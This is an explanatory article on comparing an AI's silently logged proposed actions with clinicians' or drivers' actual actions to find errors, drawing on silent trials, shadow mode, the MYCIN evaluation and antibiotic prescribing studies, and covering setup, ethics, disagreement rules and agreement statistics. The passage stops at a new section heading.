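# Using disagreement between an AI's proposed action and a human's actual action as an oversight signal

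## What is compared, and why a difference is informative

An AI system can work through the same cases as the people it might one day assist or replace, without anyone acting on its output. It logs what it would have done in each case as the case arrives, while the people decide as usual and never see the log. Hospitals, car makers and software companies all do this, under names such as silent trial and shadow mode, mostly to find out whether a system is good enough to use. The logs are also useful for oversight, because the cases in which the AI and the human differ are a sensible place to look for mistakes by either of them.

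Suppose a doctor admits a patient with suspected meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and prescribes penicillin before the laboratory has identified the microbe. An AI working from the same notes records ampicillin as its proposed treatment. Nobody on the ward sees this proposal, and the patient gets penicillin. Overnight, a program compares the two records, finds that the drugs differ, and queues the case for an infectious disease specialist, who judges whether anything went wrong.

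The ampicillin entry is the *proposed action*, which is what the AI would have done or advised, and it had no effect on the patient. The penicillin is the *actual action*, which is what the human did in the same case. A *silent run* is a period in which the AI receives real cases and logs its output, but the people doing the work don't see it. A *disagreement* is a case in which the proposed and actual actions differ under a rule that the organisers fixed in advance. A rule that compares drug names counts this case as a disagreement, but one that compares drug families does not, because ampicillin is a type of penicillin.

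### The possible states of a case

The specialist may well decide that both drugs were fine. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports judgments of this kind on treatments for meningitis. The study tested MYCIN, a program that selected antimicrobial drugs, on the records of ten past patients. This was not a silent run, but the comparison was of the same type. For each patient, eight outside specialists saw ten prescriptions in random order: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and the choices of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. The specialists did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Nafcillin in place of oxacillin counted as equivalent for one patient, and ampicillin in place of penicillin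 was an acceptable alternative for another. Chloramphenicol with ampicillin was unacceptable to every specialist who thought that the patient had tuberculosis and treated for it.

A verdict of this kind applies to one action. Once a reviewer has judged both the AI's action and the human's, the case falls into one of six states. The table illustrates these states with an imagined patient who has tuberculous meningitis and needs drugs that work against tuberculosis.

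| State of the case | What the doctor and the AI chose | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, and right | Both chose the same tuberculosis drugs | No |
| Acceptable difference | They chose different tuberculosis drugs, and either choice was defensible | Yes |
| AI-only error | The doctor chose tuberculosis drugs, the AI ampicillin | Yes |
| Human-only error | The doctor chose ampicillin, the AI tuberculosis drugs | Yes |
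| Shared error of the same kind | Both chose ampicillin | No |
| Shared error of different kinds | The doctor chose ampicillin, the AI no drug at all | Yes |

Four of the six states produce a disagreement, and all four look the same in the log, as two entries that do not match. The other two states also look the same as each other, so an agreement may mean that the human and the AI were both right or that both made the same mistake. Shared errors do occur in practice. For one MYCIN patient, who had tuberculous meningitis, five of the ten prescriptions contained either no drug or only drugs that do not work against tuberculosis. If any two of those five prescribers had been the doctor and the AI in a silent run, both would have been wrong, and the case would have reached a reviewer only if their prescriptions had differed.

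Telling the states apart takes *adjudication*, a judgement, by reviewers or based on later outcomes, of which action was right. This judgement is itself uncertain, because whether a case counts as an AI error can depend on who reviews it. MYCIN proposed penicillin alone for a patient with meningococcal (bacterial) meningitis. Four of the eight specialists had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol and rated MYCIN's choice not acceptable.

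### Why a difference is worth a look

If only one action in a case can be right, and the human and the AI chose different actions, at least one of them was wrong. An overseer can know this without knowing the right action, and can then assign reviewers to such cases.

Software engineers worked this idea out in detail before anyone applied it to modern AI. To test a program, they need to know what its output should be, and for a complicated program the only way to find out may be to follow the computer's steps by hand. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a way around this, based on work at the computer maker Digital. The tester runs several programs that should behave alike, such as C compilers, on the same input and compares the results. Computers can run millions of these tests, and people examine only the few in which the results differ.

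The inference is weaker when several actions are defensible. McKeeman met this problem when comparing compilers, because the C standard leaves some choices to whoever writes the compiler. Two compilers can give different results and both be correct, so he called a difference a "candidate" for a test that exposes a bug, and a person still had to examine each one. Medicine leaves far more to discretion than the C standard does, so a reviewer of prescriptions should expect many more harmless differences. The rarer real errors are, the weaker a lead each disagreement gives, because harmless differences can far outnumber real errors even when they occur at a modest rate.

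Sometimes neither party's judgement is at fault. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) introduced a tool that runs old and new versions of a piece of code side by side on live data and records every mismatch. GitHub's engineers usually traced a mismatch to the new code, but sometimes the bug was in the old code or the problem was in the data. Data can cause a similar problem in a hospital if the doctor examined the patient but the AI had only a chart that omitted an allergy. A reviewer who sees only the two prescriptions could easily mistake the AI's missing information for a reasoning error.

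### Three uses of the same comparison

People set up side-by-side comparisons for three purposes, which are easy to confuse because each produces much the same log.

Most silent runs in medicine test an AI before it goes live. They look for AI-only errors, often using the human's action as the standard. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test in detail, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual without seeing the predictions, which a separate research team recorded. During development the model had reached an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. In the silent trial its AUROC fell to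 0.50, which is no better than chance. At the team's chosen cut-off, the model marked all 523 kidney observations as obstructed, although only 136 were by the trial's definition.

Much of the problem came from the file format. The development images had been compressed as JPEGs, but the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs first, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The faulty version had not affected any child's treatment.

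In that trial, Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient went on to have surgery, which they acknowledge can vary with the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. So if a surgeon operated needlessly and the model had predicted no need for surgery, the trial would have counted the surgeon's error as the model's. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review from September 2026, recommends a broader comparison for AI that helps to choose heart-rhythm drugs. It recommends comparing the AI's silent predictions with how well the drugs worked and what harm they did, as well as with changes of treatment. This relies less on the doctor having been right, but it still cannot show how a patient would have fared on a drug that only the AI proposed.

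A second purpose is to audit human work. Here the overseer looks for errors that the human made and the AI did not, and treats the AI's proposal as a reason to look again rather than as the correct answer. Kwong and colleagues briefly mention this as a further benefit of silent trials, since discrepancies between a model and current care may point to ways of improving the care. In the MYCIN study, the treating doctors' drugs covered the microbe in all ten patients, so a check on that point alone would have found no problems. But in eight patients the doctors had given two or three drugs, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN had been more sparing. Yu and colleagues were careful about calling this a fault, since doctors can stop a surplus drug once they know the microbe, but extra drugs also carry a risk of toxic effects and further infections.

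Comparing an old model with its replacement is the use that people most often confuse with the others. It involves no human action, so a mismatch is not a disagreement in the sense defined above. When GitHub was rewriting the code that controls who may see which repository, it built a tool called Scientist to check that the new code did what the old code did. Scientist runs both versions in random order, passes only the old version's answer to the user and logs any difference. Comparing two AI models in this way shows a team where behaviour has changed, but not how either model compares with a competent person.

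The purpose of the comparison determines which disagreements are useful. Suppose reviewers judge 100 disagreements and find 70 acceptable differences, 20 AI-only errors and 10 human-only errors. *Precision*, the share of disagreements that contain an error of the kind sought, is 20% for a team testing the AI and 10% for a team auditing the doctors. The purpose also affects which results people discard. McKeeman's system discarded any test in which one of the comparison compilers crashed, because it was not meant to find bugs in those compilers. If a hospital testing an AI discards its doctors' mistakes in the same way, it loses the findings of an audit that its reviewers have in effect already done.

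### Where silent runs come from

The clearest early description in driving is Tesla's, from September 2016. The company wanted its cars to brake on radar evidence alone, but an overhead sign on a rising road can look to radar like an obstacle ahead. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reprints the company's plan. At first the cars would take no action, but each car's computer would compare the moments when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If drivers passed a sign safely without braking, that was evidence that braking there would have been a mistake. Fortune (2016) reported that the system would start to act only once "the data shows that false braking events would be rare". This approach became known as "shadow mode". *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla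 as the first company to propose it openly for mass-produced cars, as a way of choosing which driving data to collect.

The Toronto children's hospital did much to make silent trials known in medicine. Melissa McCradden, an AI ethics specialist who worked there, says in the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI* that her colleague Anna Goldenberg was the first to publicise their importance, in a 2019 roadmap for machine learning in health care. McCradden calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard". Kwong and colleagues place it second of three stages, after development and before a clinical study in which doctors see the output.

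Hospitals also run simpler software silently, often without comparing its output with anyone's decisions. *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* describes kidney-injury alerts that a team ran unseen for 30 days on 14 units of four Calgary hospitals to learn how many would fire, where, and for which medicines. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, from October 2026, reports a similar use of silent mode, to measure how often a new alert fires and how accurate it is before deciding whether to show it to staff. A hospital can learn from such runs that it is about to overload its staff with alerts. The runs reveal disagreements only if someone also records what the clinicians did and matches it to the alerts case by case.

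Little has been published on that matching. A team led from Adelaide University reviewed silent trials of medical AI in *Nature Health* in 2026. The preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, reports a search of three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025, which found 891 articles, of which 75 met the criteria. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the AI's output against what the clinic itself had established about the patient, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. The trials also reported less about how staff would work with the tool. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, adds that some trials relied on measures of no clinical use. An AUROC summarizes a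 model's performance over a whole set of patients, so an overseer cannot use it to identify the patients on whom the model and the doctor differed, or to tell who was right about them.

The review is part of the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international consortium that McCradden leads. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) lists three goals: to use the literature and interviews to establish how people run silent trials now; to survey experts and turn their views into practical guidance for different kinds of health service; and to produce materials for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers. The group prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants the silent stage to cover legal, economic and human questions as well as accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*,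 McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) say that a hospital could use this stage to check fairness locally and choose risk thresholds, among other things. In February 2026 there were still no formal guidelines, and McCradden wanted silent trials to be mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool. All three goals concern testing AI, and they include little about how to use a silent run to audit clinicians.

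## Running the AI silently beside the human

To use a silent run for oversight, an organisation needs two independent decisions about each case, made from the same information. If the AI or the doctor sees the other's answer, they may agree only because one copied the other, and real errors then do not show up as disagreements. Most of the setup work goes into preventing this.

### Setting up the run

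The organisers first connect the AI to live cases through the same data feed that it would use in service. Old records are easier to get, but staff have often corrected and completed them since. The event the organisers choose to start the AI on a case should not depend on the human judgement under review. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cardiology. AI models can detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors cannot, and need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. An AI that runs only when a doctor has ordered the scan can help to avoid needless scans, but it cannot find patients whose disease the doctor never suspected. In a silent run, those missed diagnoses would be human-only errors, but they would not appear as disagreements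 unless the AI ran on every ECG.

The next step is to fix when the AI must commit to a proposal. For a patient with suspected meningitis, a good moment is just before the doctor prescribes. If the AI commits an hour earlier, it might lack blood results that the doctor is about to use. If it commits an hour later, the record may contain the penicillin order or a nurse's note about the first dose, and the AI could repeat the doctor's choice. By the next morning, the laboratory may have identified the microbe, which would give the AI an unfair advantage over the doctor.

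Timestamps don't always show when information became available. A hospital system may file a laboratory result under the time when a nurse took the sample, even if the result came back hours later. A program that gathers everything dated before the prescription would include results that nobody had when it was written. Saving a copy of the record at the chosen moment is safer than reconstructing it afterwards.

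The proposal also has to be definite. Many models produce a probability, which becomes a proposed action only when someone sets a cut-off. In the Toronto trial of a model for infants with swollen kidneys, Kwong and colleagues set the cut-off in advance, aiming to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one would be particularly harmful. With language models, the software usually picks words partly at random, so the same case can produce different advice on a second run. The first answer should stand, because otherwise the organisers could unintentionally keep whichever answer best matches the doctor's.

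The log should record the exact inputs, the full output, the time and the model version. Reviewers need the inputs to distinguish a reasoning error from a missing fact. They need the version because a supplier may update the model halfway through the run, and the disagreements would then come from two different systems. If the AI consults guidelines or earlier cases, the log should record their versions too. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act will require similar records from high-risk systems, including clinical decision support. Researchers often omit the model version. Of the 131 studies of AI tools for eye images covered in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, only 35 reported it.

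The output must then stay hidden from everyone involved in the patient's care. A score is not hidden if a doctor can open it in the patient's record. And if a researcher phones the ward about allergies only when the AI has proposed a different drug, the staff will soon learn that a call means the AI proposed something else. An AI agent that can place orders itself also needs its tools blocked, since hiding its text would not stop it from acting.

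Someone who has not seen the AI's proposal should record the human's action, because a person who knows the proposal may read an ambiguous note as a match. The organisers also have to decide which human action counts, since a doctor may write an order, change it after a pharmacist calls, and change it again when lab results arrive. The first order is the fair comparison for an AI proposal made at the same time, but the later orders are worth keeping as evidence of whether the AI or the doctor was right.

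How long the AI should run silently depends on how many disagreements the reviewers need. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers hospital models that predict which patients will deteriorate. The silent evaluations of these models lasted between two weeks and ten months and averaged 4.4 months.

### Facts that only one side has

Even a well-timed run cannot give the AI everything the doctor knows. The doctor sees how ill the patient looks, hears from a relative that she never finishes a course of tablets, and remembers how she reacted to a drug last year. If none of this is in the record, the AI may propose a treatment that is sensible given the record, and reviewers can't judge its reasoning from the disagreement. The AI may also have information the doctor lacks, such as twenty years of notes that the doctor had no time to open. If the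 doctor makes a mistake as a result, it is still a human-only error, but the remedy may be more time or a better summary of the notes rather than more training.

Organisers can narrow the gap by giving the doctor and the AI the same written summary. They can also ask doctors to note the main reason for each decision as they make it. This takes time and may lead doctors to think harder than usual, but it avoids relying on their memories weeks later. If a reviewer has to ask afterwards, they should do so before the doctor learns what the AI proposed.

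Reviewers should count disagreements caused by missing inputs separately. These disagreements are still a reason for caution, because the AI would lack the same facts in live use. If allergies are repeatedly missing from the feed, the hospital should repair the feed before drawing conclusions about the AI.

### A cancer AI beside a tumour board

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run that followed most of these steps. The run tested HemaGuide, a language-model agent that recommends treatment for blood cancers. HemaGuide draws on guideline flowcharts and more than 2,000 earlier cases from Heidelberg University Hospital's tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

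For one month, HemaGuide processed each case the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing its recommendation. Zoller and colleagues instead write in their description of the methods that HemaGuide ran just before the meeting. Either way, the board's decision could not leak into the AI's input because it had not been made yet, but running the AI a full day ahead leaves more time for new results to reach only the board. HemaGuide worked from the same files that physicians had prepared for the meeting, so it had the same written information as the board, though the specialists could still add what they remembered about a patient.

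The team evaluated 64 of 92 consecutive cases. It excluded cases with too little diagnostic information, cases that were mainly presentations of scans, and cases in which the board's recommendation simply followed from the patient's enrolment in a clinical trial. These exclusions make sense for measuring agreement, but an overseer looking for the board's errors might want to include some of these cases, especially any in which the board made a decision with too little information.

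Two haematologists scored how closely each recommendation matched the board's decision, and a third settled any disagreements. They judged that 53 of the 64 recommendations (82.8%) agreed with the board. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 90%.

The team sorted the other 11 by type. Four were alternative regimens that differed from the board's choice in their specifics but followed guidelines, so they look like acceptable differences. The other seven fell into other categories, and the study's full list includes overtreatment, undertreatment, missed contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) and errors about the cancer's stage. None of the 11 involved an invented drug or fact. The list has no category for a mistake by the board, because the study used the board's decision as the standard. Zoller and colleagues acknowledge that tumour boards differ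 from one another, and they recommend that independent outside experts judge the cases in future studies. An overseer would need that judgement on all 11, since in any of the seven the error could have been the board's alone.

HemaGuide's recommendations may also not be fully independent of the Heidelberg specialists' judgement, because it drew on a store of earlier cases. The software excluded other records of the same patient, so it could not look up the answer, but it could still have picked up the specialists' habits, which would explain some of the agreement. A test on 555 past cases from Munich University Hospital eases this concern. HemaGuide agreed with the Munich board in 81.8% of them without any local adjustment, almost the same rate as in Heidelberg. However, the two hospitals may share habits too, since both are large German teaching hospitals.

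### Finding out why a model failed

When the Toronto kidney model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in its first silent run, Kwong and colleagues considered three explanations. The infants were younger than those in the development data, at 35 weeks on average rather than 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and processing.

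The team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero raised it to 0.57, and doing the same for the side raised it to 0.54. Only switching to JPEG files made a large difference, raising it to 0.85, or 0.84 without the ages and sides. The two groups of children did differ, but the file format caused nearly all of the drop in performance. In the second silent run, after retraining, the model scored 0.92 with the images alone and 0.91 with the ages and sides added.

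Joshi and colleagues suggest that reviewing the differences between the two populations before the silent run could have saved time and resources. They count file format among those differences, and it was the one that mattered. Comparing only the children's ages and kidney sides would have sent the team after the wrong causes. Another easy check is to look at the spread of the outputs in the first few days. This model marked every kidney as obstructed, a sign that something was probably wrong.

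Such a check matters even more when the run is meant for oversight, because a technical fault can overwhelm reviewers with false disagreements. If reviewers had counted every mismatch between the model's prediction and the decision to operate as a disagreement, they would have flagged 387 of the 523 kidney observations, none of which would have been evidence about the surgeons.

Fixing the AUROC would still have left many disagreements to review. In the second silent run, at the chosen cut-off, the model detected 97% of the obstructed kidneys but correctly classified only 54% of the others as unobstructed. Among 711 observations, that makes about 290 disagreements in which the model predicted an obstruction and the child did not have surgery for one.

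### Consent and ethics review

Ethics boards usually consider a silent run low-risk for patients because it doesn't change their care. McCradden and Anderson (2022), in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, set out what research ethics requires at the silent stage. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, define a similar stage for American review boards, in which the AI's output must neither influence care nor enter the official record. If it does either, the study counts as a clinical intervention and needs stricter review. They want the board's approval letter to list the specific controls that keep the output away from decisions. Longo and colleagues add that silent studies typically qualify for expedited review, although the board must also decide whether the AI is legally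 a medical device.

Researchers often do not need to ask each patient for consent. In Heidelberg, the ethics committee approved the HemaGuide project, and the team relied on a German law that allows a hospital to use its own clinical records without consent. The hospital replaced patients' names with codes and processed the data on its own premises. American review boards can waive consent. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* describes a waiver for a study in which a language model read radiology reports. The board granted it because the risk was minimal, the research was impractical without it, and it would not harm patients' rights or welfare. Sometimes a board decides that a project is not research on human subjects. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* reports that a University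 of Utah board did so for a tool for finding cancer patients who might be suited to hospital-level care at home, classing the project as quality improvement.

Patients may object to the use of AI even where the law permits it. When Kwong and colleagues gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits, 68% of the 44 who replied supported the use of AI in their care. The others worried that it would replace their contact with the physician, or felt they knew too little about AI. A short notice explaining that nobody will act on the AI's output would address at least the first worry.

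An audit of human decisions produces evidence about particular members of staff, who could be embarrassed or disciplined as a result. They should know that the run is taking place, who will see the results and whether managers can use them. Knowing this may make them more careful for a while, so they may make fewer errors during the run. Telling them is still worthwhile, because staff who discover a secret audit are unlikely to cooperate with the next one.

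### When the hidden output points to a dangerous error

Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin for a patient whose chart records a severe penicillin allergy. The hidden AI proposes a different drug, citing the allergy. The first dose is due in an hour. A researcher reading the log could prevent a possibly fatal reaction by calling the ward, but the run would no longer be silent. The organisers have to decide beforehand what that researcher should do, because an hour is too short to consult an ethics committee.

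Read strictly, Eto and colleagues' conditions for a silent study rule out the call, because the AI's output would influence care. The rule makes sense because nobody yet knows how reliable the AI is, and acting on its alarms could harm patients who were receiving the right treatment. The first version of the Toronto model, for example, would have raised an alarm about every kidney. That argument is much weaker once a clinician has opened the chart and seen the allergy. They then know about the danger whatever the AI's record, and a research protocol is a poor reason to keep quiet about it.

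One defensible solution is to seal the log until it is too late to act on it, for instance until the patient has gone home. Nobody then has to choose between protecting the patient and protecting the study, and no intervention based on the log can distort the measurement. However, some patients may suffer harm that a reader of the log could have prevented. This arrangement suits the first run of an unproven AI, or work in which mistakes are rarely dangerous within hours.

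The alternative is a narrow emergency route. The organisers list the few kinds of disagreement that are both dangerous and urgent, such as a drug to which the patient has a recorded severe allergy, or a tenfold overdose. When one occurs, a clinician outside the treating team checks it against the chart within minutes, and calls the ward only if the chart itself justifies the call. The ethics board should approve this route in advance, because each call turns that case into an intervention. Someone also has to be on duty whenever the AI is running, including at night, so the list must be short. The organisers should not let researchers browse the log in real time without any rule.

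Some duties to the patient remain even when the log is sealed. Reviewers may find an error weeks later that harmed a patient. British healthcare organisations have a statutory duty of candour, which requires them to be open after a patient has been harmed, and *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* discusses what this duty means when AI is involved. The plan for the run should therefore name someone to report such cases to the hospital, so that the hospital can tell the patient.

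Intervening also changes what the run measures. Suppose 1,000 prescriptions produce 40 disagreements, of which 10 are human-only errors. Three of those errors are dangerous enough to call the doctors about, and the doctors correct them. If the analysts compare the AI's proposals with the final prescriptions, these three cases look like agreements. Precision falls from 25% (10 of 40) to 19% (7 of 37), and the missing errors are the most dangerous ones. Comparing the proposals with the original prescriptions instead keeps all 10 errors in the count.

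The outcome data are harder to correct. If the call stops the penicillin, the patient won't react to it, and a reviewer who judges by outcomes could conclude that the original prescription was harmless. The call also shows the doctor an example of what the AI objects to, so later decisions on that ward are no longer fully independent of the AI. The team should log the time of every call, exclude those patients' outcomes from the adjudication, and analyse the ward's later cases separately.

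## Deciding which differences count as disagreement

Once both actions are in the log, the organisers need a rule for which pairs go to reviewers. The same log can yield a few dozen disagreements or several hundred depending on the rule, so a disagreement rate means little to anyone who doesn't know which rule was used. The organisers should fix the rule before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the number they hoped for.

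### One hospital's records under several rules

*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's choices with those of doctors at an emergency hospital in Bucharest. The study covered 493 admissions from 2020 to 2024 in which doctors suspected an infection and started antibiotics within 24 hours. In February 2026 the team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the facts recorded on each patient's first day and a summary of local bacteria and the drugs that worked against them, then asked it for a regimen (a drug or combination of drugs). The study was retrospective rather than a silent run, but it produced the same pairs of proposed and actual actions.

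Only 57 pairs of regimens (11.6%) from the doctors and the model were identical, and 345 (70.0%) had no drug in common. The team's main measure was much narrower. Hospitals try to limit their use of the broadest antibiotics, a policy called stewardship, because overuse helps bacteria become resistant. The team wrote a stewardship rule about three groups of drugs: carbapenems, drugs against the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and drugs against MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus. A regimen broke the rule if it included any of these without a documented reason, such as septic shock or a recent hospital stay.

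By this measure, the doctors and the model differed in just 92 admissions. The doctors alone broke the rule in 76 and the model alone in 16. Both broke it in 8, and neither did in the other 393.

| Two regimens count as a disagreement if | Admissions flagged | Share of 493 |
|---|---|---|
| they are not exactly the same set of drugs | 436 | 88.4% |
| their main drugs differ | 356 | 72.2% |
| they have no drug in common | 345 | 70.0% |
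| only one of them breaks the stewardship rule | 92 | 18.7% |
| their weighted penalties for breaking the rule differ | 95 | 19.3% |

### What each rule catches and misses

Requiring an exact match would have sent nearly nine in ten of these cases to reviewers. Many were probably substitutions of one suitable drug for another, such as nafcillin and oxacillin, which a specialist in the MYCIN study rated as equivalent. An exact match on drug names can also miss serious errors, because two records that both list "ampicillin" match even if one dose is ten times the other.

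Comparing categories of treatment instead of exact treatments stops harmless substitutions from counting as disagreements, but it also hides any error within a category. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) describes a comparison of ChatGPT-5 with a tumour board on 179 patients with colon cancer. With three categories (observation, chemotherapy with one type of drug, or a stronger combination), the two agreed on 70.4% of patients, which left 53 disagreements. With only two categories, chemotherapy or observation, they agreed on 91.1%, which left 16. In the 37 cases that no longer counted as disagreements, both sides wanted chemotherapy but differed on how strong it should be. The AI tended to favour more treatment than the board, so a hospital worried about overtreatment would want to see those 37 cases.

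For doses, the usual rule is a numerical threshold. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counted two insulin doses as in "clinical agreement" if they changed the patient's dose in the same direction and differed by no more than 20%. The AI agreed with an expert panel on 81.42% of 226 doses, which left 42 disagreements. A threshold like this can miss a small error in a patient who is very sensitive to insulin.

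A tight threshold can also give reviewers too many cases if one side always doses higher. In a study of 60 women with diabetes in pregnancy, Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, found that clinicians' first daily dose was on average 13.3 units below ChatGPT's. A tight threshold could flag most of these women, and reviewers would have to consider each time whether ChatGPT's starting doses are too high. Settling that question once, on a sample, would be quicker.

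Counting only the cases where one side alone broke a written rule gives far fewer disagreements, and each comes with a reason to look. But this method finds only the errors the rule was written to catch. The Bucharest rule penalised only overtreatment. In five admissions GPT-5.2 proposed no antibiotic, which cannot break a rule against unjustified antibiotics but could be very dangerous if the patient had a bacterial infection. Antonie and colleagues also checked 158 admissions in which the laboratory had grown a microbe and tested drugs against it. Only the model's regimen was active against the microbe in 23 of them, and only the doctors' regimen in 10. Those 10 may be serious errors that only the AI made, and the stewardship rule was not designed to find them.

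A hospital can also check its doctors' prescriptions against a written rule without any AI. In Bucharest, that would have found 84 breaches. Comparing the prescriptions with the model's proposals finds only 76 of them, because it leaves out the 8 cases in which the model broke the rule too. For auditing human work, the AI is more useful where nobody has written a rule.

Weighting differences by possible harm lets reviewers start with the worst ones. The Bucharest team gave two penalty points for an unjustified carbapenem and one for an unjustified drug from either of the other two groups. Weighting flagged three more cases than the plain rule did. In all three, both the AI and the doctors had broken the rule, but the doctors had broken it more heavily. The team chose the weights as a practical ranking and did not claim that the weights measured harm.

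When the options have a natural order, the weight can depend on how far apart the two choices are. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* reports a test in which clinicians and language models sorted patients into three classes of heart risk. Its scoring counted an error of two classes four times as heavily as an error of one. No clinician made a two-class error, but several models did, and a plain count of mismatches would not have shown this. Any weighting can miss a kind of difference that nobody gave a weight. Weights also don't account for how long each case takes to review.

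Rules can be combined. For antibiotics, a sensible starting point would be to flag cases in which only one side would treat at all, cases in which only one regimen was active against the microbe the laboratory later found, and one-sided breaches. In Bucharest, this combination would have flagged at most 130 admissions, about a quarter of the total.

### What a breach meant in Bucharest

The split of 76 to 16 against the doctors counts breaches of rules that the team wrote for the study, which were not the hospital's own policy. It does not take patient outcomes into account. If the record did not mention a risk factor, the team assumed that the patient did not have it. A doctor who prescribed a carbapenem because the patient was visibly getting worse would therefore have broken the rules unless someone had recorded a reason that the rules accepted.

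The model had an easier task because it was given only recorded facts and the rules were based on recorded facts, so a cautious reading of the record would usually satisfy them. Some of those facts may have been recorded after the doctor prescribed, since the model received data from the whole first day. Antonie and colleagues therefore present their result as closer agreement with their rules, not as evidence of better care. Reviewers would have to check the 76 cases to learn how many were human-only errors.

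### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Most studies summarise a comparison by its *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which the AI and the human did the same thing. This can be high just because one action is nearly always chosen. Suppose doctors order a head scan for 5 of 100 patients and the AI also proposes a scan for 5, but only one patient is in both groups. The AI and the doctors disagree about 8 patients and agree not to scan 91. Raw agreement is 92%, although they agree on only one of the 9 patients whom either would scan.

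*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance if each side kept its own rate of ordering scans but picked patients at random. Both would then choose a scan in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases and no scan in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

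A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each side had instead ordered scans for 50 patients and they had still disagreed on 8, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

Real studies show the same effect. In Bucharest, the doctors and the model either both followed the stewardship rule or both broke it in 401 of 493 admissions, a raw agreement of 81.3%. Kappa works out at only about 0.08, so whether the doctor had broken the rule was a poor guide to whether the model had. *The Performance of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in Interpreting Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Text Reports* gives almost the same raw agreement, about 81%, between two language models and clinicians on how to manage thyroid lumps, but with a kappa of about 0.61.

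Kappa can mislead in the other direction. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, explain that it falls when one category is very common, even if the two sides rarely differ, and they warn against comparing kappas across studies. They describe an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to the raw agreement rate. For the same 100 head-scan patients, AC1 is about 0.91 and kappa is 0.16. The safest course is to publish all four counts (both, doctor only, AI only, neither) so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

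None of them can make up for a comparison that was not independent. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 between an AI's antibiotic advice and physicians' choices. But the physicians could see the AI's advice when they answered, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system. The infectious disease specialists, who were best placed to object, agreed with the AI in only 2 of 6 cases.

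### Turning free text into categories

All these rules require actions to be in a form that software can compare. The Bucharest team made GPT-5.2 choose from a fixed list of drug codes and converted the pharmacy's records of the doctors' orders to the same codes. A final check found no drug without a code. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), the AI agent placed its orders using standard medical codes in a simulated patient record, so its actions were already comparable. Comparing whole sequences of such orders is harder.

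Doctors' notes are less tidy, with brand names, instructions such as "continue usual medicines", and conditional plans such as adding a second drug if the fever returns. The organisers should decide in advance how to code each of these. They should also watch the "other" category closely, because any two plans coded as "other" will count as a match even if they differ.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

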